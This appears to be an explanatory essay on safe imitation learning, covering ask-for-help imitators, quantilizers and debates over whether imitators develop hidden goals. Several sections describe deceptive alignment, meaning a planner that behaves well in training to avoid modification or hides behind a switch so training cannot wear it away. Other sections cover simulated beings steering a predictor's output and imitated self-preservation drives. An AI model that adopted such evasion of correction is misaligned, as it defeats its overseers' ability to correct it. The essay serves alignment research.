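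The last theorem covers unlikely events. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, and $p$ its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator, with the true policy in the retained set all along, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p} \;-\; 3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

This goes to zero as $p$ does, no matter how bad $B$ is. Earlier guarantees cap the loss that any event can cause. Cohen and colleagues object that an event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than one that rises from 1% to 2%, since people take care to keep devastating events rare.

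However, the bound is very weak at realistic probabilities. Even in an easy case, with two equally weighted candidates, two actions, $\alpha = 0.005$ and 100 steps, it falls below 1 only when $p$ is smaller than about $10^{-9000}$, so it gives no information about an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. In practice, the bound is useful for acts that the demonstrator would never commit.

An intermediate result in the proof is more useful than the final theorem. Each timestep multiplies the risk by at most $1+\theta_t$, so if the probabilities of asking never add up to more than 10 over the imitator's life, the total factor is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-billion event then has a chance of at most about one in 45,000. The final theorem is much weaker because $B$ might be an unusual history in which the imitator keeps asking far longer than expected. The paper calls the dependence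 on $\alpha^{-3}$ "unfortunate" and leaves open whether better bounds exist.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. An employee of an expensive travel agency picks restaurants for three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She makes each choice at random, saying yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Twelve probabilities, one for each choice and client, describe her behavior, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidate models. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities over 100 times better than the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits the first time the imitator recommends a restaurant without one.

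With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the human about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Requests arrive at only three-eighths of the steps, and no model predicts that the employee does anything at the other steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the requests. It was also very cautious in the probabilities it used. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model gave one combination of choices for the second client a probability of 0.22. A rival model about four million times less likely gave it 0.11, and the imitator used the lower value.

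The theorem doesn't explain this success. If the candidates start with equal weight, its bound on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but over 32,768 steps that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The world is also easy, since the employee is exactly one of the candidates and the imitator's choices affect nothing later except whether a client leaves. The result suggests that the imitator can do far better than its worst-case guarantee, but it hardly tests whether one mistake leads to another.

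### What the guarantees assume

The most demanding assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. If the true policy is missing, all the retained models may give the same wrong answer, and the imitator will act on it without asking. They suggest that the imitator would probably still be safe if the closest candidate made bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this.

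Choosing $\alpha$ is also hard because it should be a few orders of magnitude below $w$, which is unknown. The true policy may drop out of the retained set if $\alpha$ is too large, while a smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator keep asking for longer. When $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $w$, the bound on asking grows roughly as $w^{-4}$, so halving $w$ multiplies the bound by about 16. One remedy is to let the demonstrator take every action for a while and then treat the resulting posterior as a new prior. This works quickly if many wrong candidates soon make bad predictions, but slowly if each is wrong only once and at a different time from the others.

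Christiano raised a case of this slow kind in the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In a simplified version, there are $N$ equally plausible candidates, and each wrong one makes a single catastrophic prediction, at a different time from the others. The imitator can't tell in advance which candidate is wrong about which decision, so it has to ask about nearly all of those decisions. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$, and $w$ could be astronomically small for a detailed model of a person.

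Cohen replied that this would not happen at first. Ordinary data would eliminate a large share of the candidates at each step, so the number of questions would initially grow only with the logarithm of $1/w$. The remaining trouble would come from candidates that predict the demonstrator well and then deliberately err at a chosen moment, and its extent would depend mainly on their weight relative to the honest model's.

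Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for two actions and deterministic models that makes this dependence explicit. Suppose the harmful candidates have total prior weight at most $\varepsilon$, and the true model has prior weight at least $\delta$. The imitator acts without asking only if every surviving candidate predicts the same action, or if the candidates for one action outweigh those for the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Early questions each remove about half the surviving weight, and later ones each remove at least one candidate, so the total number of questions is around $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at one in a million, the imitator asks on the order of a thousand questions.

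Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for deterministic humans, but he thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. He argued that for models a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the honest model took 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the difference, which matters because a company could ask a thousand questions but not $2^{100}$.

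The method also needs a person who is always available, and it assumes that waiting for her is safe. If the clerk has gone home on Friday evening, for example, a supplier's deadline may pass while the system waits for her answer. Christiano worried about this happening on a larger scale, with many such systems stopping to wait at the same moment.

The KL bound and the result on unlikely events need a further condition, which the paper calls fairness. The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. This condition may fail if a supplier can tell the assistant's emails from the clerk's, if the clerk gets out of practice because the assistant now does her routine work, or if she starts answering its questions without reading them.

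### Using similarity instead of a list of models

Some assumption about the demonstrator seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general any algorithm either constantly asks for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that avoids both outcomes when the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable.

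*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds on that result without using a posterior over models. It assumes that the distance between situations can be measured and that what the agent learns in one situation mostly holds in nearby ones. The agent asks for help when its situation is far from those it knows. The number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, again without resets.

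The bound on the shortfall depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, halving the average shortfall per step would take about four million times as many steps. Somebody also has to supply a good measure of distance between situations. An assistant with a crude measure would treat the fraudster's email as familiar, because it resembles the supplier's ordinary messages in almost every word.

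### Approximating the imitator

The exact method is intractable because it would have to track an enormous number of models at once. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent. They say that how to approximate the imitator is an open question and that no state-of-the-art language model is trained this way.

One substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained on the same record from different random starting points. The imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any of the networks gives it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevantly different model of the demonstrator that is consistent with the data. The guarantee holds for an action only if at least one network gives it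 no more probability than the demonstrator would. If five networks all give a 1% probability to something the clerk would never do, the assistant will do it one time in a hundred.

Ensembles have helped in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment in which an imitator became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when the ensemble's members differed enough, though in a setting with restarts. But low disagreement can be misleading. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that penalizes an imitator during training for entering situations where an ensemble's predictions spread out more than they usually do on the demonstrator's data. When the imitator drew its actions from a Beta distribution while the ensemble used Gaussian ones, the spread often stayed below the penalty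 threshold, so the imitator was rewarded almost everywhere. An assistant that used such a signal to decide when to ask might hardly ever ask.

The most similar practical method may be consensus sampling, which combines finished models (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*). It draws an output from one of the models at random, then accepts it with a probability that is low if some of the other models assign that output a low probability. After $R$ failed attempts it abstains. For the two models of the clerk, with one attempt and the strictest setting, it rings with probability 0.5, pays with probability 0.3 and abstains with probability 0.2, the same probabilities as the imitator. A second attempt lowers the probability of abstaining to 0.04 but raises the probability of paying to 0.36.

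This method needs only samples and probabilities from each model, which language models can provide. But it has a different guarantee, which is that for any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, where the user chooses $s$. If all the models are unsafe in the same way, the combination is too. The method also doesn't learn from a demonstrator's answers, so there is no reason to expect it to abstain less over time.

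That rate could be high for language models because, as Kalai and colleagues note, even harmless models may overlap very little in the outputs to which they give high probability. The imitator would have a similar problem if it chose its text word by word. If it asked the human with a probability of only 1% at each word, it would finish a 200-word email without asking about 13% of the time.

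## Whether an imitator could develop goals of its own

A system that imitates people well in unfamiliar situations probably contains something that plans. Suppose a clerk emails the bank on the 24th of each month to ask for a statement she needs by the 30th, because the bank takes three working days to send it. An imitator could predict this email from her habit alone. But if the bank slows down or the director moves the deadline, only an imitator that works back from the deadline, roughly as she does, will predict the new date.

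Both sides of this debate accept that an imitator could contain something that pursues goals. In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, Michael Cohen, who had proposed the scheme, said the point of imitating humans was to get a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive mesa-optimizer", because people are like that. (A mesa-optimizer is a trained system, or part of one, that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.) Critics worry about a goal-directed subroutine, a part of the imitator that plans toward its own goal instead of working out how the clerk it imitates would pursue hers. Such an assistant might call suppliers and close the books for a year, then send the company's money wherever it served the subroutine's goal.

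Cohen and Hutter reject six versions of the worry that an imitator could develop a subroutine with its own goal. These versions differ on where the goal would come from and why training wouldn't remove it, so an answer to one may not address another.

### Planning without human limits

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) considers a flexible model with some bias toward simple explanations. If developers train it to predict human decisions, it should learn to approximate the process behind them, including planning, but it won't match that process exactly. People plan only so far ahead, and their wants are limited. The imitator might learn to plan without those limits, in which case money, access and control would help it achieve almost any goal.

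Unlimited planning may also be simpler to describe than the clerk's planning, because describing hers means adding how far ahead she looks, which shortcuts she takes and what she doesn't bother to do.

Cohen replied in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread that the data would rule out the hypothesis of an unlimited planner almost at once, because people visibly don't act like one. Suppose unlimited planning takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the clerk's kind, which makes it about a million times more probable at the start. The director leaves her screen unlocked, and the clerk walks past. If the unlimited-planner hypothesis gives that a probability of 0.01 and an accurate model of the clerk gives it 0.5, the ratio falls by a factor of 50. Four such decisions would make the accurate model more probable, and the clerk makes dozens in an ordinary week.

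That seems decisive against an imitator that plans without limits everywhere, but it is weaker against one that matches the clerk in every recorded situation and plans without limits only in some situation missing from the record. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model is "curiously cumbersome", since it needs one rule for most contexts and a different rule for the special ones. They also point out that no recorded human action looks like optimal planning. Agonizing over the wording of a paper for hours is thorough, but optimal planning could mean taking over the world first to make sure the paper comes out well.

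The reply assumes that training finds the simplest explanation of all the data. Krueger called Cohen's argument very good but hadn't decided whether it settled the matter. He said he was picturing a neural network, not an ideal Bayesian. He suggested that networks often learn in a series of "aha" moments, first finding a general idea and then refining it. This would leave a dangerous period after a network learns to plan but before it learns the limits of human planning. Cohen and Hutter seem to have something similar in mind when they consider a messy system that finds an explanation close to the right one. They say an advanced algorithm will probably make a small edit if it leads to a better explanation.

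A dangerous period during training need not cause harm, because in behavior cloning nobody carries out the network's outputs until training is over. The period matters only if someone deploys the half-trained version or the planner prevents the later refinement. In his post, Krueger doesn't argue that either would happen. He grants that mistakes in imitating a human may be fairly harmless, suggests that designers could restrict the model to prevent planning-like solutions, and says he is significantly uncertain about how much the problem matters.

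### A part that decides what to think about

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a powerful oracle, a system that only answers questions, would need goals to do its thinking, because it has to decide which information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code. People overlook this because answering "7:30" when someone asks the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on a watch you bought on purpose and a brain that evolution spent a long time optimizing.

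Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators, then object to it. In their version, good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to. The part of the imitator that makes those choices must aim at accurate predictions. Most aims are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so this part will try to gain that control. Their first objection is that making an accurate prediction is a very short-term aim, and conquering the world would do little to help achieve it. Their main objection is about what this part would have to represent.

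To choose well, the part needs a model of what its choices cause. One model covers only the computation that produces the next prediction. Another places that computation inside a physical computer on Earth, where an unusual choice might also disturb the hardware and send a signal to the outside. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because manufacturers work hard to prevent such side effects. The first model is simpler, so the part would use it and have no reason to look for side effects to exploit.

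Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model needs extra information, even if anything that predicts people well must already know a lot about Earth and its computers. A model used for choosing must also predict what would follow from choices that the part doesn't make. Knowing how the world works doesn't settle how to insert a hypothetical choice into it, so the model needs an extra component that specifies which machine would change and how. Picking out one computer among ten billion takes about 33 bits, for example, and those bits alone would make an ideal Bayesian learner favor the narrow model by about ten billion to one.

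This reply is strong for an imitator trained on a fixed record, where a prediction has no further effect once it is scored. However, it depends on the learner having a strong preference for simplicity, which a real neural network may not have. The reply is also weaker when the record changes. Suppose the company retrains its assistant every month on the latest mailbox, which now includes people's replies to the assistant's own emails. The data then contain evidence that outputs affect the world, and an assistant could raise its later scores by writing emails that make people's responses easier to predict. An assistant that aims only to get its current prediction right still has no reason to do this, but the company is now relying on its aim staying that narrow.

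Yudkowsky made the related point in a January 2023 tweet that if a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning, it has that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter cite the tweet, and their restatement adds that the reasoning part then discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

They reply that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. Suppose the assistant is predicting the next message from a suspected fraudster and, to do so, works out how he could move £40,000 through three accounts. This only produces values in memory that affect a prediction about text, and no money moves. The planning part could act by itself only if it had to work out which values to write into the computer's memory in order to change the outside world, and predicting people never requires that. I think this is the clearest of the six replies, and it depends very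 little on assumptions about simplicity. However, the system still contains a working planner, which later training or a user's instructions could connect to real actions.

### Predicting people is harder than being one

An imitator's safety also depends partly on its being no more capable than a human. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human text need not stop at human ability. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list chose the primes and multiplied them. A system that predicts the text from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying them.

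Predicting text can be harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the experiment, which the researchers didn't have to foresee but the model does. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict immediately. Yudkowsky imagines a person making up random words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind so perceptive that it gives "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the first three. Its logarithmic loss on that word is ln 5, or about 1.6, compared with about 10.8 for a predictor that spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 words. Training therefore continues to favor better models of the speaker long after the predictions are as good as a human could make.

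Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought its title claimed more than its argument supports. One said the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. Another noted that people also face tasks, such as chess, that can be done better than any human does them. Yudkowsky endorsed a reading on which fully solving the task of predicting text is harder than doing it as well as a human would, which is true of nearly every task. Another comment said that "GPT" can mean two things, one of which deserves the name "simulator". On that view, a trained predictor can generate whole passages that resemble its training data by sampling one prediction after another.

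Cohen and Hutter don't discuss this essay, and it doesn't argue that predictors acquire goals. Its example of an actress even supports their position. An actress who plays you and knows which mistakes you would make will make those mistakes on stage, even if she is much cleverer than you. Similarly, a very capable predictor of the clerk would still do what the clerk would do.

The list of primes is a harder case for them. A predictor good enough to complete it would write out the two secret factors of a bank's public encryption key when given the key. The sampled text would go beyond what any human could do, because the text gives the result before the steps that produced it. An imitator that sees everything the clerk sees and copies her step by step has much less opportunity to do this than a model trained on finished documents. The claim that an imitator of humans can't produce a plan beyond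 human ability is therefore more likely to hold for recorded actions than for internet text.

### Imitating in training in order to act later

In the cases so far, training can still correct the subroutine. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe what they call deceptive alignment, in which a planner avoids correction by behaving well during training.

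In one example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-square grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, as many times as possible. The task runs five times, and the trainers can modify the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this does better by its own objective if it does what its trainers want during training.

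Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen:

1. The planner's objective extends past the next change to its parameters.
2. The planner can represent the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Cohen and Hutter complain that readers apply this argument to imitators although its examples involve agents trained by reinforcement learning. The complaint isn't entirely fair, because the paper also mentions a system that forecasts technology stocks. Data about current AI might improve that system's forecasts and also reveal its own situation. Forecasting is close to imitation, so the example suggests that predictors could meet the second condition too. The third condition may be even easier to meet. If the assistant learned from emails sent before July,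 it can infer from any email dated July or later that training on that record has ended.

The first condition is much harder to meet. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage an objective that lasts across parameter updates. Their most plausible case is a task in which actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. An imitator's predictions have no such effect on a recorded mailbox, since the next email is the same whatever it predicts. Cohen and Hutter build their first reply on this, arguing that training keeps a subroutine only because it helps the current prediction, so nothing favors one that represents a world after the next update. They add that the planner would also need some account of what counts as "itself" after an update, and that planning programs work well without one.

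An imitator must represent people's long-term goals to predict them well. A good model of a clerk, for example, must represent her concern for next year's audit and for her pension. Predicting her doesn't require the imitator to have long-term goals of its own. But this doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the network reuses, in some unintended way, the machinery it developed to represent her goals.

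### Whether training would wear the planner away

In their second reply, Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a deceptive planner somehow arose, ordinary training should remove it. To pass as the clerk, the network must contain a part that works out what she would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. They say a rock could do this just as well, so training should replace the planner with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. Even a clever planner couldn't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve, and neither option lets it control the thousands of separate adjustments that follow.

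A little calculus shows what the reply needs. Write the network's output as $z = h_\theta(x) + s_\phi(x)$, where $h_\theta$ computes what the clerk would do in situation $x$ and $s_\phi$ is whatever the planner adds. While the planner is hiding, $s_\phi(x) = 0$ in every recorded situation. Training adjusts the planner's parameters $\phi$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi},$$

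where $L$ is the loss. On a single example, the first factor is almost never zero, because the imitation is never perfect. The second factor measures how much the planner's contribution would change if its parameters changed slightly. If the planner holds back through a delicate calculation, that factor is not zero either, so each update disturbs the planner with no regard for its end. But if a switch inside the network cuts the planner off firmly in every recorded situation, small changes to $\phi$ make no difference. The second factor is then zero, and training leaves the planner alone.

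Hubinger and colleagues seem to mean the second case when they write that a deceptive planner's objective may "crystallize". They argue that once the objective stops affecting the outputs, training does little to change it, apart from random drift and any general penalty on complexity. Many developers apply such a penalty through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by one part in 100,000, a parameter that does nothing else keeps about 37% of its size after 100,000 steps, and less than 0.005% after a million. A planner that survives a short training run might therefore not survive a long one.

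Training can't improve a planner that never affects the output, so a competent planner behind a closed switch would have to come from somewhere else. The most likely source is the machinery that predicts the clerk's own planning, which training can improve because it is in constant use. Cohen and Hutter compare such shared machinery to that of a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a song, and then trains only on pictures. Its ability with songs will fade as the shared parameters specialize. They expect the same to happen to a network that both imitates and decides whether to imitate.

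They say the argument isn't conclusive, that recurrence or shared parameters complicate it, and that they trust it less than arguments that apply to any architecture. That seems right to me. The erosion claim makes a lasting deceptive planner look unlikely in an imitator, but it depends on details such as the form of the switch, the amount of weight decay and the length of training.

### A hidden sender behind the data

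In 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument about predictors that consider an enormous range of explanations for their data, such as every possible computer program, and give more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. According to Cohen and Hutter's restatement, those beings might guess that predictors elsewhere are simulating them, and could then broadcast data that matches what such a predictor is trying to explain. After matching the clerk's emails for years, they would send one well-timed "mistake" that led to the construction of an AI serving their interests. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would output the mistake. Christiano thinks only that the argument may be correct for the advanced systems that people will end up building.

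The dispute is over which explanation is shorter. The beings don't know in advance which data to copy, so they must choose at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. The explanation that includes them takes $u$ bits to describe their universe, $b$ bits to specify that they broadcast in this way, $w$ bits to say which world they picked, and $\ell$ bits to say where in that world the data come from, for a total of $u + b + w + \ell$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor could instead describe the same set of worlds directly in $d$ bits, without the beings, for a total of $d + w + \ell$. Both totals include $w + \ell$, so the explanation with the beings is shorter only if $u + b < d$.

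Critics of Christiano's argument think that beings inside one of the predictor's explanations are very unlikely to try to manipulate its output, because intelligence alone wouldn't lead them to do so. The beings would also have to disregard the resources the scheme used and accept never learning whether it worked. If the explanation containing them were shorter than the ordinary one, we ought to believe it about our own lives too. Christiano's defenders can answer that the beings work out for themselves which worlds are exploitable, so the predictor doesn't need extra bits to describe that set. Nobody has calculated the length of either explanation, and I don't see how anyone would. But the beings would need more than a slight chance of being real to have much influence, because in a predictor that averages its explanations by weight, an explanation with a weight of a millionth can add at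 most a millionth to the probability of any output.

The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. It argues that the beings would be running inside a system that uses the prior, so understanding the prior well enough to control it would have to take less computing power than using it. One reply to the post is that such gaps in computing power are common, since almost every problem can be solved by both fast and slow methods. Either way, the argument applies most directly to an idealized predictor with vast computing power. It applies less to a neural network trained by making small adjustments to a single model to improve its predictions, unless the network itself learns to reason about such beings.

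A predictor could also settle on a false explanation of its data in a more ordinary way. In a 2022 piece of fiction by Gwern Branwen, as Cohen and Hutter read it, a text predictor comes to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the plot. Branwen thought this possibility was worth discussing but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor should favor the true explanation, that humans wrote the data, unless someone deliberately starts the story. Even then, it would be copying a human author who has no working plan for conquest. A company might still worry about a predictor that plays a rogue AI badly, because it could delete accounts without being unusually intelligent.

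### Human drives, and what evidence there is

The most substantial recent work on this question is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote. It says that training on human text plausibly leads a system to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Those drives could be dangerous in a system with more than human ability. This risk comes from accurate imitation, unlike the feared case of a subroutine with goals alien to humans.

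The danger an imitator poses depends on what people would do with more power. When a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper circulated in 2024, Vasco Grilo argued that most people lose interest in further wealth at some point, so a good imitator would too. Matthew Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get and keep it. He still thought imitators were probably safe, but only because they would lack the power to do great harm.

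Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by building a predictor that does not imitate people. It would learn from statements that record who said what, and when. Friday's email would be entered as "a message from the supplier's address claimed that its bank details had changed". The company could ask for the probability that the details really had changed, rather than what the clerk would type next. The predictor would be trained to explain expressions of human goals as evidence, which would not encourage it to adopt those goals. Training would use only a fixed dataset and would never reward a prediction for its effects once deployed. This also rules out the monthly retraining that weakened the reply to *Dreams of Friendliness*. A separate safety check would withhold any answer that raised the predicted risk of harm too much.

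The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this check. To cause harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and the paper argues that such patterns are rare among the predictors training could start from. If harm required ten underestimates, each with an independent chance of one in a hundred, all ten would occur together once in $10^{20}$ cases. But a goal-directed subroutine would produce all ten at once, so their chances wouldn't be independent. The theorem therefore holds only if such subroutines are rare to begin with and training doesn't favor them by accident. Krueger and Hubinger dispute much the same assumption about imitators. The paper also sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into these statements but doesn't give a finished method.

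The arguments on both sides rest mainly on thought experiments. Cohen and Hutter report no experiments, and Krueger's post and Yudkowsky's two essays include none. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems. But the best-known cases can't show what prediction alone would produce, because they involve assistants that developers had trained further after the prediction stage.

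The claim that training erodes an idle planner looks the easiest to test. An experimenter could install a hidden behavior in a network trained only to predict text, such as one that appears only in emails dated after a certain day, then continue ordinary imitation training on earlier emails and measure how long the behavior lasts at different levels of weight decay. If it vanished quickly, that would support Cohen and Hutter's second reply. If it persisted, training could fail to remove such a planner, but the experimenter still wouldn't know whether prediction ever creates one, because she installed this one herself.

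## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better human actions

A faithful imitator does about as well as the person it copies, and a company may want something better. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to do better by using the proxy reward to select among human actions, within a limit that the designer sets.

The designer supplies a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability that the clerk would take each action in the current situation; a proxy reward $U$, which ranks the actions; and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The q-quantilizer then works as follows.

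1. It sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list, adding up the clerk's probabilities, until the total reaches $q$.
3. It picks at random from the actions it has passed, in proportion to the clerk's probabilities. If the last action takes the total beyond $q$, only the part that fits counts.

At $q = 1$ the quantilizer simply imitates the clerk. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer that takes the best-scoring action the clerk would ever take. For Friday's email, which the clerk responds to by paying at once 5% of the time, the quantilizer pays at once half the time at $q = 0.1$ and every time once $q$ falls to 0.05.

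### A cap on every action

Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Above the cut-off this is $D(a)/q$. At the cut-off it is that or less, and below it is zero. So for every action,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that each action does, which nobody needs to know but which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up gives

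$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the clerk's. A disaster she would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in 100,000 with $q = 0.1$, and at most once in 10,000 with $q = 0.01$.

The designer doesn't have to list the disasters or foresee why they might score well. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that finds it can lower cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. A maximizer with a carelessly chosen score might do that, but a quantilizer almost never will, as long as the people in its base distribution almost never would.

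The tenfold increase is the worst case, in which every disaster falls within the top tenth. If the score were unrelated to harm, the quantilizer would be no more dangerous than the clerk. But a designer should probably plan for something near the worst case, because actions that exploit a flaw in the score get high scores.

### Several choices in a row

The cap applies to a single choice, so the risk can multiply over a series of choices. Suppose that emptying the company's bank account takes five separate actions, and that at each stage the clerk would take the next one about 6.3% of the time. She would then complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If the score ranks the bad action first at every stage, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes each one 63% of the time and completes all five about once in ten attempts, which is $10^5$ times the clerk's risk. With six choices, the limit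 rises to a million times the clerk's risk, so it no longer restricts the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster.

For $T$ choices the factor is $1/q^T$, so an assistant that makes hundreds of decisions a day has no useful guarantee unless $q$ is very close to 1. To keep the factor at ten over 100 choices, $q$ must be about 0.977, so the agent discards only the worst-scoring 2.3% of the clerk's behavior at each step.

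A quantilizer could instead choose once among whole plans. It would sample complete weeks of the clerk's conduct, score each week, and pick at random from the top tenth. The factor for the week would stay at ten, however many actions the week contains. But this requires predicting how each plan would turn out before the agent carries it out, and one choice among weeks selects much less strongly than a choice at every step. Matching the selection from five top-tenth choices would require $q$ to be one in 100,000, which raises the factor to 100,000, the same as for the five separate choices.

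*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a quantilizer that chooses once. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state and observed the reward there. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward met some threshold, goes there and stays. A few states are corrupt, meaning that the reward the agent observes there is false. If 1,000 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most 10 of them are corrupt, the agent's true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, even if the corrupt states are worth nothing. An agent that instead goes to the state with the highest observed reward may stay in a corrupt state permanently. The scheme assumes that visiting every state is harmless, which wouldn't be true if the agent controlled a bank account.

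*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, covers the harder case, where the agent chooses at every step. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty on the reward, which amounts to assuming that the costs of separate rounds are independent. Under that assumption, the best policy can depend on the current state alone, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But each penalty applies to a single step, so it could cover the five-step theft only if the current state recorded the earlier steps.

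### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other strategy can promise more, under certain conditions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated the result and worked out what happens when the conditions fail. He splits what the designer really wants into the proxy reward $U$ and a hidden part $I$, which covers everything the designer left out. The demonstrations say something about $I$, because a clerk who neglected what the company cares about would not have kept her job. Carey therefore assumes that her hidden losses average at most $k$ per decision. If $I$ is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

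$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

No other strategy earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same worst-case hidden loss. Suppose a strategy makes one action ten times as likely as the clerk does, and raises no other action's likelihood by more. If all the hidden harm lies in that action and the clerk's hidden loss still averages $k$, the strategy's averages $10k$, the same as the worst case for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. Among strategies that make no action more than ten times as likely, that quantilizer earns the most proxy reward, because it raises the likelihood of the best-scoring actions by the full factor of ten and never takes the rest.

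The formula also shows how to choose $q$. Suppose the scores of the clerk's possible actions are spread evenly from £0 to £100, and $k$ is £2. The guarantee is then $100 - 50q - 2/q$ pounds per decision. Pure imitation ($q = 1$) guarantees £48. The best choice is $q = 0.2$, which guarantees £80. At $q = 0.01$ the agent scores nearly £100, but it could be losing £200 in ways the score doesn't measure.

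An agent that always takes the single action with the best weighted sum of score and human-likeness does much worse on this measure. If the clerk would take that action once in 10,000 times and the agent takes it every time, the hidden loss can be 10,000 times hers. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, each exact action has probability zero under the base distribution and the loss has no limit at all. Carey points out that the published methods he knew of for combining imitation with reward were weighted sums of this sort. (A limit on the KL divergence, another form of bounded imitation, restrains the average departure from human conduct and not the largest one.)

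All this depends on $I$ having an upper limit. Ringing the supplier catches fraud, a large benefit that the on-time score ignores, and the quantilizer rings half the time, compared with 95% for the clerk. If hidden benefits can be as large as $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$. With $q = 0.1$, hidden benefits of up to £10 per action can lower the guarantee by £90.

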